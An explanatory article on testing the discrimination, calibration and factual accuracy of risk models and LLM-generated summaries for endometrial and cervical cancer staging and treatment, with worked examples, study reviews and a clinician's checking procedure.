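A model's predicted risks have to pass tests of both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, and is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman who has the outcome than to one who does not, with ties counting as half. As with the concordance index, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates. If a model gives 200 women a 10% risk of recurrence, about 20 of them should have a recurrence.

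A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Suppose 1,000 women have the five-year risks below, and a model predicts twice the true risk for each woman.

| Women | True risk | Recurrences | Model's prediction | ESGO band for true risk | ESGO band for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 25 | 10% | Low | Intermediate |
| 250 | 10% | 25 | 20% | Intermediate | High–intermediate |
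| 150 | 20% | 30 | 40% | High–intermediate | High |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 80% | High | High |

The AUC is 0.73. It would be the same with the true risks, because doubling every number leaves the order unchanged. But the model predicts 240 recurrences and only 120 occur. If clinicians matched its predictions to ESGO's bands, 900 of the 1,000 women would move up a group. The first 500 might have brachytherapy they did not need, and the 150 in the third row might have chemotherapy as well as radiotherapy.

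Dividing observed by expected recurrences (120/240 = 0.5) reveals this error but can miss others. A model that predicts double the true risk for half its patients and too low a risk for the rest could still predict the right total. The evaluator should therefore group patients by predicted risk and plot the observed rate in each group against the prediction. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, while those from the model that predicted 240 recurrences would all fall below it.

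Such a plot is hard to interpret when the groups are small. If five of 50 women have a recurrence, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%, which covers three of ESGO's four bands.

Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor discrimination. A statistician with enough local follow-up data could halve the predictions in the example, but rescaling cannot fix a model that ranks patients in the wrong order. The same tests apply when an LLM writes "about 15%" in a summary. Without follow-up data on patients who received that figure, a clinician has no reason to treat it as a probability.

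### ENDORISK, a model for use before surgery

ENDORISK estimates, before a woman has surgery for endometrial cancer, the probability that the cancer has reached her lymph nodes and the probability that she will survive the disease for five years. It is a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. University of Twente's *Clinical decision support for treatment and prognostics of gynecological cancer* (2022) describes a network of 18 variables, built from clinical, histological and immunohistochemical data (protein stains on the biopsy). The clinician enters the available findings, and the network updates the probabilities of the remaining variables.

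A network with just two variables shows how this works. About 10% of women with endometrial cancer have node metastases. Suppose, for illustration, that a stain is abnormal in 50% of women with node metastases and in 15% of those without. If the stain is abnormal, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(metastasis | abnormal) = (0.50 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) = 27%

If the stain is normal, the probability falls to about 6%. If nobody has done the stain, it stays at 10%.

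The network can therefore give an estimate when findings are missing, whereas a rule engine may have to report several possible stages. But an estimate of 10% based on a full set of tests looks the same as one based on almost none. A summary that quotes an ENDORISK estimate should list the findings used to produce it.

The developers trained the network on 763 patients from ten European centres. Grube, Reijnen and colleagues later tested it on a population-based series from Tübingen in Germany, in *Improved preoperative risk stratification in endometrial carcinoma patients* (2022). *External validation study of endometrial cancer preoperative risk stratification model (ENDORISK)* (2022), a second group's test in Brno in the Czech Republic, concludes that the model predicts well for women at low risk of node metastasis but needs more training for high-risk or advanced disease. That limits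 its use, since a confident but inaccurate estimate could do the most harm to women with the most dangerous tumours.

A newer version, *ENDORISK-2*, adds POLE, microsatellite instability (another test for mismatch repair deficiency) and the depth of muscle invasion on ultrasound or MRI. Its developers validated its predictions of lymph node metastasis in 581 patients from Brno and 247 from Tübingen, with AUCs of 0.79–0.87. It was about as accurate with the cheaper protein stains as with the molecular inputs, which helps hospitals that cannot sequence POLE.

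These are good results for ranking patients, but the AUC doesn't measure whether a predicted risk of 5% is accurate. The number of women with metastases also limits how precisely anyone can check this. If the usual 10% of women had metastases, the Tübingen cohort would include only about 25 cases.

ENDORISK-2's developers suggest it could identify women with low-grade cancer who can safely avoid lymph node surgery. However, the European guideline recommends sentinel node biopsy for women with low-grade cancer too. A low predicted risk means a biopsy would probably find no cancer in the nodes. Researchers would have to follow women who did not have a biopsy to show that omitting it is safe. After the operation, the pathologist's report on the nodes replaces the prediction.

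### Three language models on 35 invented cases

Perrone, Parisi and colleagues in Rome tested whether LLMs could assign the stage, risk group and treatment together. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) describes the methods and results of their paper in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics*. Two gynaecological oncologists invented 35 postoperative cases to cover the 2025 European risk groups, and they also wrote the reference answers.

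On 21–23 March 2026, the researchers submitted every case to GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They started a new chat session for each case and used the same prompt, which did not include the guideline text. Two experts scored the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third helped resolve disagreements. They gave 2 points for the right treatment, stage and risk group, 1 for the right treatment with incomplete agreement on staging, and 0 for the wrong treatment.

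They separately recorded major safety issues, meaning advice that could plausibly lead to clinically meaningful overtreatment, undertreatment or other inappropriate care. The counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.3 Instant | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully concordant (2 points) | 23 (65.7%) | 1 (2.9%) | 3 (8.6%) |
| Median score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
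| Major safety issue | 8 (22.9%) | 17 (48.6%) | 19 (54.3%) |
| Recognised missing information | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Gemini's lead is too large to be due to chance, but even Gemini gave potentially harmful advice in more than a fifth of the 35 cases (95% confidence interval about 12–39%).

In the six cases in the last row, the researchers deliberately left out a decisive finding. GPT-5.3 and Claude each did not request more data in three of them. This part of the test is valuable because real records have such gaps, but six cases are too few to rank the models. Seo and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they tested whether LLMs could judge eligibility for insurance reimbursement in gynaecological cancer. The models' most common error was to infer eligibility when they should have withheld judgement.

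The researchers then reran the 12 cases in which no model had scored 2, with the full guideline supplied. The median score rose from 0 to 2 for both Gemini and Claude. Safety issues fell from eight to none for Gemini and from ten to four for Claude. GPT-5.3 still had five safety issues, and its scores did not change significantly.

The retest suggests that the guideline text helps some models, but it probably overstates the benefit. Gemini had scored 2 in exactly 23 of the 35 cases, and 23 cases were not retested, so the 12 retested cases must be the ones Gemini had failed. Its score for full concordance on those cases could therefore only rise or stay at zero. LLM answers vary between runs, so some might also have improved on a second attempt without the guideline.

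For the other two models, the retest left out the cases containing 21 of their 36 safety issues (9 of Claude's 19 and 12 of GPT-5.3's 17). A hospital repeating the test should run every case both with and without the guideline. Dukes, Yost and colleagues (2026) used a similar design, submitting 50 de-identified gynaecological cases to GPT-5 alone and to a version that retrieved American guidelines.

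### The right treatment from the wrong stage

The headline figures of 65.7% and 2.9% make GPT-5.3 look far worse at choosing treatment than it was. Its median treatment score of 1 means that it chose the right treatment in at least 18 of the 35 cases. If safety issues arose only where the treatment was wrong, it was also right in at most 18, so the total is exactly 18 (51%). It got the stage and risk group right as well in only one of those cases. Under the same assumption, Gemini chose the right treatment in at most 27 cases and Claude in at most 16.

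This happens because several stages lead to the same treatment. For example, a low-grade, p53 abnormal tumour that has invaded 60% of the muscle is stage IICm under FIGO 2023, but a model that applies FIGO 2009 may stage it as IB. If the model also classifies abnormal p53 as high risk, it will still recommend radiotherapy with chemotherapy.

*The Gynecology Oncology AI Race*, a comparison of four AI platforms on five tumour board cases, includes a similar error. All four platforms noted the aggressive cell type of a high-grade endometrial cancer with less than 50% muscle invasion, yet called it stage IA. Under FIGO 2023 it is stage IIC, unless it has a POLE mutation. The study reports no notable staging discrepancies with the tumour board, so the board presumably used the older staging rules too.

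In the Athens study, *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology*, ChatGPT also agreed with the board more often on treatment than on stage. A wrong stage matters even when the treatment advice is right, because another doctor may later use it to quote a prognosis or check whether a woman can enter a trial.

The three-point scale also gives 0 to a model that gets the stage and risk group right but recommends the wrong treatment, the same score as a model that gets everything wrong. The first model might only need a corrected treatment table. Separate marks for stage, risk group and treatment would show where each answer failed.

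The design has other limits. Two experts wrote both the cases and the answers, so a model could lose marks for choosing an option that the guideline allows but the experts did not prefer. The cases were spread across all the risk groups and included a smaller share of routine low-risk tumours than a clinic would see, so a hospital should not expect the same 22.9% error rate. Invented cases are also tidier than real patient records.

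The ranking is little help in choosing a supplier, because GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are faster versions of their model families and a hospital might well choose a more capable one. The more lasting finding is that three widely available models, given clean inputs, all produced unsafe advice without the guideline.

### Scoring over- and undertreatment

Perrone and Parisi's count of safety issues measures something a patient would care about, which many LLM studies do not. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, a study of abnormal cervical screening results, criticises earlier work for this omission. One of its examples is the test by Pavone and colleagues, who asked 50 guideline questions but did not classify the errors or use safety as their main measure.

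However, a single count of safety issues doesn't show how many involved undertreatment and how many involved overtreatment. The two should be counted separately, because undertreating eight patients could lead to eight avoidable recurrences, whereas overtreating eight would cause side effects without much benefit.

To score the advice, the evaluator needs to know which treatments the guideline accepts. *Real-World Guideline Concordance and Potential Overtreatment Following Primary Radical Hysterectomy* provides a model from cervical cancer. For women at lower risk after surgery, it counted any adjuvant treatment as potential overtreatment. For those at intermediate risk, it accepted either observation or radiotherapy, but counted chemotherapy as potential overtreatment if there were no high-risk features. It did not describe decisions made before the guideline existed as non-compliant.

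The same approach works for endometrial cancer. The table below applies it to the options Concin and colleagues give for each risk group.

| Correct risk group | Potential undertreatment | Within the guideline | Potential overtreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None possible | No adjuvant treatment | Any adjuvant treatment |
| Intermediate | None possible | Vaginal brachytherapy or no treatment | External beam radiotherapy or chemotherapy |
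| High–intermediate | No treatment, unless the case supports it | External beam radiotherapy or vaginal brachytherapy | Chemotherapy |
| High | No treatment, or radiotherapy alone | Chemotherapy with radiotherapy, or chemotherapy alone | Depends on the case |

Concin and colleagues allow doctors to consider no treatment for patients at high–intermediate risk, especially those with a low-grade tumour, clear nodes and no substantial LVSI, but an expert has to judge those cases individually. Treatment also varies within the high-risk group. For stage III and IVA tumours that are MMRd, they ask doctors to consider adding an immune checkpoint inhibitor (a drug that helps the immune system attack the tumour) to chemotherapy. A system could therefore assign the right risk group but omit that drug from its treatment advice.

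A score based only on treatment can also miss a wrong risk group. If a system puts the woman in the invented summary at low risk instead of intermediate, it will recommend no further treatment. The guideline allows this for both groups, so it counts as neither overtreatment nor undertreatment. But her clinicians may then not offer her brachytherapy, which she might have wanted.

### The study that linked outcomes to AI advice

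One study appears to go further and show that women do worse when doctors give less treatment than an AI system recommends (Aliyev et al., *Concordance between multidisciplinary tumor board decisions and AI-based recommendations in endometrial cancer*, *Clinical and Translational Oncology*, 2026). The results below come from a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site.

Aliyev and colleagues looked back at 150 women with endometrial cancer. They gave an LLM each woman's clinical and pathological findings, without a molecular class, and asked what the European guideline would recommend. The LLM and the tumour board agreed in 76.7% of cases, which was only "fair" agreement by kappa. Agreement did not independently predict survival. But when the board chose less treatment than the LLM recommended, 67.9% of the women had an event, usually a recurrence or death, compared with 40.0% when the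 two agreed (hazard ratio 1.94).

These percentages fit 19 events among 28 women and 46 among 115. That leaves only seven women whose board chose more treatment than the LLM, too few to show whether overtreatment did harm. The small numbers also make the hazard ratio imprecise. A rough calculation from the event counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1–3.3.

The main difficulty is why the boards chose less treatment. Boards often withhold chemotherapy or radiotherapy because a woman is frail, has another serious illness or does not want it. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in tumour boards, notes that boards have overruled AI advice for such reasons when the AI's input omitted them. Frail women are more likely to die whatever treatment they have, and recurrence-free survival normally counts death from any cause as an event.

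Omnicuris points out that the undertreated women had more favourable characteristics at the start. If those were features of the tumour, the women could still have been frailer. Based on the E-value, a standard calculation for unmeasured confounding, frailty could explain the whole association if it were linked to both less treatment and a worse outcome by a risk ratio of about 2.5.

The LLM also lacked the molecular class, so it could not distinguish a high-grade tumour with a POLE mutation from one with abnormal p53. If a board knew that a tumour had a POLE mutation and rightly gave no treatment, the study would have counted the woman as undertreated. An LLM can also misread the guideline, as the Rome study shows, so some of the 28 may not have been undertreated.

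Even without these problems, the study would not show that AI advice improves survival, because no board saw the advice. The LLM only labelled past decisions as above or below the guideline, which a clinician with the printed tables could also have done. The result is a reason to examine why those 28 women had less treatment, starting with their fitness and their own wishes. It does not support Omnicuris's claim that the role of AI in preventing undertreatment is now "undeniable".

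## Testing the text of a summary for false and missing statements

Suppose the woman in the invented summary had pelvic radiotherapy for rectal cancer 15 years ago, and this is documented in a letter in her record. Her summary would still give the right stage (IBm MMRd) and risk group, and "consider vaginal brachytherapy" would still follow the guideline. But it would leave out the fact most likely to change that advice, because previously irradiated tissue may not tolerate more radiotherapy. A test of the stage or risk group would not detect the omission, since neither depends on earlier radiotherapy.

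A system can also find the right facts but still get the stage wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 LLMs on the records of 405 patients with cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat. In the staging task, GPT-5.1 scored 90.0 out of 100 for finding and using the relevant evidence but 54.2 for its staging decisions. A hospital therefore has to test the text and the stage separately.

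### Six kinds of fault

| Fault | Record | Summary | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | Grade 3 endometrial tumour, stage IIC, POLE not tested | "No POLE mutation" | Stage unchanged, but nobody orders the test that could lower it to IAm |
| Altered number | Kidney function (eGFR) 38 | "eGFR 83" | Stage unchanged, but she may receive cisplatin, which can damage the kidneys |
| Lost negation | "No invasion of the cervical stroma" | "Invasion of the cervical stroma" | Endometrial stage IB becomes IIA |
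| Wrong date | MRI shows a 4 cm cervical tumour before chemoradiotherapy and none after it | "MRI shows a 4 cm tumour" | Treatment appears to have failed |
| Omission | Surgeon could not remove all of a stage III endometrial cancer | Remaining tumour not mentioned | Stage unchanged, but the guideline's risk groups do not apply |
| Unwarranted certainty | 3 cm cervical tumour, "pelvic node of uncertain significance" on a scan | "Pelvic node metastasis" | Stage IB2 becomes IIIC1r |

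The review *Large language models in healthcare* groups these faults differently. It separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source (for example, by dropping a negation), from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain (such as an invented test result).

Most of these faults closely resemble errors found in real systems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. Two of them wrote up physical examinations after telephone calls. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) found that some summaries from their company's cancer app gave the wrong weight or listed a completed chemotherapy appointment as upcoming. Clinicians make such errors too. Fox and colleagues checked one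 clinician's note in which a doctor's "I think" about a bruise had become a definite diagnosis.

Omissions seem to be more common than false statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger study of clinical notes, by Asgari and colleagues, which found rates of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations across 12,999 sentences. At that hallucination rate, about one in four 20-sentence summaries would contain a hallucination if errors are independent. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or management.

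### Checking a summary claim by claim

The test has four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims that can each be true or false on their own. "Grade 2 endometrioid carcinoma with focal LVSI" contains three.
2. Match each claim to the passage in the record that supports it, and check the date. If the MRI report supports a claim but the later pathology report contradicts it, the claim fails.
3. List the facts the summary should contain. Someone who has not seen the summary should do this from the record.
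4. Rate the harm that each false or missing statement could do.

Here is a second invented summary for the same woman, including her earlier radiotherapy in the record. The surgeon removed only pelvic sentinel nodes.

> The patient is 62 and had a total hysterectomy, removal of both ovaries and tubes, and a sentinel node biopsy. She has a grade 2 endometrioid carcinoma that invades 60% of the myometrium, with focal LVSI. The pelvic and para-aortic nodes are negative. The tumour is MMRd with normal p53, and the FIGO 2023 stage is IBm MMRd.

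The count below treats the operation as one claim and leaves out the stage, which has its own test.

| Content | Claims made | Claims supported | Facts required | Facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, operation, tumour type, grade, depth of invasion, LVSI, pelvic nodes, mismatch repair, p53 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Para-aortic nodes negative | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cervical stroma clear | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
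| No POLE mutation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier pelvic radiotherapy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 12 | 9 |

The share of supported claims is 9/10, or 90%, and the share of required facts included is 9/12, or 75%. Both depend on how the evaluator splits the text. Counting the operation as three claims would raise the first figure to 92%, so the evaluator needs to set the splitting rules before the test.

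The percentages also don't show how harmful each error is. The missing POLE and cervical results matter little here because a reader can infer both from "stage IBm MMRd". The false claim about the para-aortic nodes is worse, since it could stop someone from following up a suspicious node on a scan. The missing radiotherapy is the most dangerous error, yet the summary would still have scored 75% if it had included the radiotherapy and left out her age. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 patient visits, individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a low average can include errors as dangerous as the missing radiotherapy.

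Harm ratings need a written scale. When Fox and colleagues had two LLMs grade the importance of the same facts without a written scale, agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.18). Two models with a written scale reached a kappa of 0.66, although the models and facts differed between the two comparisons. An independent clinician who used the scale on 12 findings gave the same grade for nine and differed by one grade on the other three.

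Clinicians also disagree about what a summary should include. Lin and colleagues showed two clinicians 250 possible omissions from hospital summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of them, but both confirmed only 71. In gynaecological cancer, the list of required items can start with the staging inputs. The clinicians then have to agree on the rest, such as other illnesses, earlier treatment and the woman's wishes.

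A doctor's existing summary may not be a reliable list to check against. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and most of the discrepancies were missing facts.

### Microsoft's tumour board summaries

Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, applied a version of this method to the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents prepare cases for tumour boards. They tested only the agent that writes the patient's history. The test included 71 cancer patients whose cases had been discussed at molecular tumour boards, which use genetic findings to plan treatment.

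The TBFact measure uses an LLM to split the agent's summary and a reference summary into claims and to label each claim as high, medium or low importance. The LLM then classifies each claim as fully, partly or not supported by the other summary. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the agent included, and precision is the share of the agent's claims that also appear in the reference.

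| Facts | Recall, general prompt | Recall, specialised prompt | Precision, specialised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| High importance | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The specialised prompt listed the facts a tumour board needs and instructed the agent to give them in date order. It improved recall considerably, which suggests developers should include such a list in the prompt. They should then repeat the test for false statements, because Zhang and colleagues found that checklist-like prompts improved decisions but made the answers less faithful to the record.

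The agent's precision was low partly because it produced about 61 facts per patient, while the reference summaries contained about 22. Many of its facts were therefore absent from the reference summaries but not false. When the researchers compared the agent's facts with the patients' notes, they found support for 96.3%. Most of the rest were inferences from several notes, such as a statement that the patient had had multiple operations.

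However, this check accepted a fact if at least one note supported it, even partly. A depth of invasion taken from an MRI report would pass even if the pathology report had replaced that figure. The 96.3% is therefore weak evidence that summaries avoid findings from the wrong date, which are a particular risk in staging.

The recall figure is also hard to interpret. Blondeel and colleagues call 0.84 "strict", meaning that only fully supported facts count, but in the same footnote they give partly supported facts half a point. They also report that the agent captured 94% of high-importance facts when partial matches count in full. If the 0.84 includes half points, the agent fully included only 74% of these facts and partly included another 20%.

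The reference summaries were imperfect. They came from short case presentations in meeting transcripts, which an LLM had rearranged into a standard format. The researchers then removed the reference facts they could not find in the available records, keeping 75.1%. Removing them is fair to the agent, but in a hospital the removed facts might include something the surgeon knew and had not written down. Blondeel and colleagues conclude that the agent matched the quality of current summaries. Their design can't establish this, because they treated the human summary as the correct answer and never scored it against the full record.

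### The 94 lung cancer pathology reports

A Northwestern University study compared LLM and physician summaries with the original documents. Six open models summarised the pathology reports of 94 patients with lung cancer. The university's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports* says that oncologists rated the results against summaries that physicians had already written. The largest differences were in molecular and genetic findings, which the LLM summaries included more often.

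Four of the six models scored higher than the physicians for completeness: DeepSeek-R1, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. The ASCO Post's *Large Language Models May Generate Concise, Coherent Pathology Summaries, Reducing Physician Burden* reports no significant difference in correctness between these four and the physicians. The result is encouraging for hospitals that can't send records outside, because these models are fairly old and can run on a hospital's own computers.

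The comparison favours the models, though. *Application of Large Language Models for Condensation of Oncopathological Reports*, a conference abstract by Liu, John and colleagues, reports that the patients had all consulted the same thoracic radiation oncologist and that the physician summaries came from the consultation notes. A doctor writing such a note may leave out a result that does not affect the decision about radiotherapy, whereas the models only had to condense the reports. The study also used automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measure overlap in wording with the original, so copied text scores higher.

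The study did not test whether a model can assign a stage, choose between a scan and a pathology report, or find the relevant reports in a full record. It also did not test whether doctors made better decisions with the summaries. The abstract lists potential harm among the ratings but gives no result for it. The researchers want more validation before they deploy an app based on Llama 3.1.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), an earlier study of a different task, found that LLM-generated notes scored lower than physicians' notes on a five-point scale, with 4.00 compared with 4.16 for completeness and 4.06 compared with 4.50 for patient safety. A handoff note depends on choosing what the next doctor needs, which may be harder for a model than condensing a pathology report, and a tumour board summary requires both skills.

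### Using one LLM to grade another

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so many developers use a second LLM to do it. These graders are fairly good at detecting whether a text supports a claim. In Blondeel and colleagues' study, the grader agreed with medically trained reviewers on 88% of these judgements, but on only 60% of judgements about how important a fact was.

LLM graders are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered statements. Fox and colleagues made flawed copies of accurate consultation notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Fox's company, Composo, uses LLM graders commercially. The study measured how often a grader scored the flawed copy below the original, counting ties as half, so that 0.5 is chance. Across eight grader designs, this rate was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered statements but only 0.50–0.63 for omissions. Two of the designs showed the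 same gap with a model from another company, so a hospital can't assume that a grader using another company's model will detect omissions that the first one missed.

Omissions are probably harder for graders to detect than false statements because they leave no text to check. Rewording the prompt or taking several votes did not solve the problem. Graders did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best version that used a single request detected only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. For staging inputs, a hospital can avoid part of this problem by having ordinary software check that every entry on the extraction form appears in the summary.

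Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a record a doctor would include in a summary. An LLM then checked whether a new summary covered the highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians both confirmed 28.4% of the omissions this system proposed, compared with 6.8% when an LLM judged importance instead. The researchers did not measure how many omissions either system missed. A model trained this way may also learn to ignore facts that doctors habitually leave out.

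LLM graders can also raise false alarms for trivial reasons. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, an LLM gave some summaries low scores for completeness. The researchers read these summaries and found that their main fault was not repeating the patient's name after the first sentence. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that LLM graders can favour longer answers and their own answers. A hospital that uses an LLM grader should have clinicians check a random sample of the summaries it passes as well as those it flags.

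### Whether a model can say that information is missing

A summary can be faithful to an incomplete report and still mislead if it does not mention what is missing. In *Large Language Model-Based Automated Tumor, Node, Metastasis Staging and Resectability Assessment*, Fujisawa, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the staging definitions and 101 Japanese CT reports of pancreatic cancer, and asked it to assign each category and list any information it lacked. A radiologist with four years' experience set the reference answers from the same reports.

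| Category | Reports with missing information | Gaps the model identified |
|---|---|---|
| T (tumour) | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| N (nodes) | 35 | 30 (85.7%) |
| M (metastasis) | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| Whether surgery can remove the tumour | 6 | 3 (50%) |

The two perfect scores are based on seven gaps in total, so the result for nodes is the most informative. The model detected when a report omitted the nodes entirely, but it could miss that an exact count was lacking when the report gave only "multiple". In endometrial cancer, "LVSI present" with no quantity is the same kind of gap. The model also failed to detect when a report described contact between the tumour and a blood vessel but omitted how much of the vessel's circumference was involved, which surgeons need to know.

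The model sometimes guessed even when it had identified missing information. It scored perfectly for identifying missing T information, yet it assigned T3 to one of the four reports in which the radiologist could not assign a T category. The radiologist also considered three tumours unclassifiable for surgery, and the model classified all three as locally advanced and unresectable. A test should therefore record separately whether the system mentions the missing information and whether it still gives an answer.

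Fujisawa and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for the list of missing information, but their results allow a partial estimate. The model did not assign a T category in three of the 97 reports where the radiologist assigned one, or an N category in two of 85. Rates this low would be acceptable in a clinic. However, the prompt asked for missing information, so the study does not show that a model would report it unprompted in an ordinary summary. The models in the Rome test on invented endometrial cases sometimes failed to do so.

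A hospital can run its own test by taking a set of complete reports, deleting one staging input from each, and mixing them with intact reports. Every mention of the input has to be deleted, and this is difficult because a report can state the same fact in several places. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues edited, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of their attempts to completely remove a fact failed an independent check. If a tester deletes the depth of invasion from a report's conclusion but leaves it in the microscopic description, a system that takes the depth from that description has read the report correctly.

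## Checking one patient's summary before it is used

Validation on past patients gives a hospital an error rate, but a clinician still has to check whether an individual patient's summary is right. Whoever does this needs access to the full record and enough training to read an MRI or pathology report.

### The check in order

1. Confirm that the summary and every report behind it belong to the same woman and the same cancer. Note the date of the newest report, any result still outstanding and the FIGO edition.
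2. For each staging input in the summary, open the source report and find the sentence that gives it. Write down the report and its date.
3. Put the summary aside and read the reports for findings it left out, using a fixed list of the inputs for that cancer.
4. Work out the stage from these findings without looking at the AI's stage.
5. Compare the two stages, then the two sets of findings.
6. Take any disagreement to the radiologist, the pathologist or the tumour board.
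7. Record the stage, the edition, the findings, who decided and why. Correct the summary so that nobody copies the old version.

Bhatla, Aoki and colleagues (2025) state in *Cancer of the cervix uteri*, FIGO's latest report on cervical cancer, that clinicians assign the stage once all the imaging and pathology reports are available and do not change it later, even if the cancer returns. A summary written before the PET-CT result arrives is therefore provisional, and one that gives a new stage to a woman with a recurrence misapplies the staging system.

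Naming the edition may not be enough either, because versions of FIGO 2018 differ on tumour size cut-offs as well as micrometastases. The table published in 2019 puts a tumour of exactly 2 cm in stage IB2, whereas the 2025 report puts it in IB1.

The second and third steps look alike but find different errors. Tracing each statement in the summary back to a report will reveal an altered number or a lost "no", but not a finding that the summary omits. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the record. For cervical cancer, the list is tumour size, vagina, parametria, pelvic wall, kidneys, pelvic nodes, para-aortic nodes, bladder, rectum and distant organs. Each item needs a finding or the words "not reported".

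Most of the checking concerns negative findings. Stage IIB, for example, requires invasion of the parametria and the absence of any finding that would make the cancer stage III or IV. It makes sense to start with the most advanced stage and work down, because a single positive finding at a higher stage overrides those at lower stages.

In the fourth step, the checker should use a staging calculator. Cheng and colleagues found that specialists staged far more endometrial cancers correctly with a calculator than by looking up the rules. A checker using a printed table could easily disagree with a correct AI stage and, after several false alarms, stop trusting the check. The calculator should not share code with the AI system's rule engine, or any mistake in the coded rules will affect both.

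If the findings match but the stages differ, the first thing to check is the staging edition. If the stages match but the findings differ, the summary still needs correcting, because another doctor may use its findings to plan radiotherapy.

Who settles a disagreement depends on what it is about. A radiologist can look again at a doubtful node, and a pathologist can count the affected vessels when a finding is recorded as "LVSI present". Cases where two tests conflict, or where the rules don't cover the findings, belong with the tumour board. Asking the AI system again doesn't settle a disagreement, because a second answer adds no evidence about the patient.

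### A pelvic node missing from the summary

Here is an invented summary for a woman with newly diagnosed cervical cancer.

> The patient is 47 and has squamous cell carcinoma on biopsy. MRI shows a 4.5 cm cervical tumour with right parametrial invasion that does not reach the pelvic wall. The vagina is clear, and there is no hydronephrosis. The cancer is FIGO 2018 stage IIB.

The patient's name, hospital number and dates match, and no results are outstanding. The checker opens the MRI report and finds support for every statement in the summary. The report confirms that there is no hydronephrosis (swelling of a kidney, usually from a blocked ureter).

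The checker then reads the whole MRI report alongside the list of inputs. The conclusion describes only the tumour and the parametrium, but the body describes a 13 mm right external iliac node with a necrotic centre, "consistent with metastasis". The external iliac nodes are pelvic nodes. No report describes enlarged para-aortic nodes or distant spread.

The checker assigns stage IIIC1r under FIGO 2018 because of this node. The AI's stage is correct for the findings in the summary, so rereading the summary against the FIGO table would not have revealed the error.

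A clinician can quickly check the summary's stage against any TNM code in the record. *The Role of Imaging in Cervical Cancer Staging* explains that the 2021 TNM categories are aligned with FIGO 2018 and that pelvic node involvement is N1. This woman's cancer would be T2b N1 M0. If "N1" appears beside "stage IIB", either something is wrong or someone has used an older FIGO edition.

The next step is to call the radiologist, because scans can be wrong. *Treatment for locally resectable stage IIIC1r cervical cancer* notes that CT, MRI and PET-CT all produce false positives and false negatives for lymph node involvement. If the radiologist is confident after looking again, the stage is IIIC1r. If she is in real doubt, the lower stage, IIB, applies until someone resolves the doubt.

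The entry in the record can be short:

> The FIGO 2018 stage is IIIC1r (MRI, 3 March). The AI summary gave IIB because it omitted a right external iliac node described in the body of the MRI report. Dr Shah, radiology, reviewed the scan on 5 March and considers the node metastatic. The FIGO 2014 stage is IIB.

The correction may not change her main treatment. American guidelines recommend chemoradiotherapy with brachytherapy for all stage IIIC1r patients, and women with stage IIB cancer usually have chemoradiotherapy too. But the radiotherapy team needs to know about the node to plan the dose to it, and her outlook is different.

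### Why the entry gives two editions

The last line of that entry matters for pembrolizumab (Keytruda), an immune checkpoint inhibitor that doctors can add to chemoradiotherapy for some cervical cancers. FIGO revised its cervical staging in 2018, but the drug's US indication is still stage III to IVA under FIGO 2014, according to Keytruda's *Advanced cervical cancer*, the manufacturer's page for patients.

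RxLess' *Keytruda Drug Information* reproduces the label wording for the form of the drug given under the skin, which also lists anatomical criteria. The cancer must involve the lower third of the vagina, with or without extension to the pelvic wall, or have blocked or disabled a kidney, or have spread to adjacent pelvic organs. The list omits lymph nodes because they did not affect the FIGO 2014 stage. Merck (2024) also used FIGO 2014 terms to announce the European approval.

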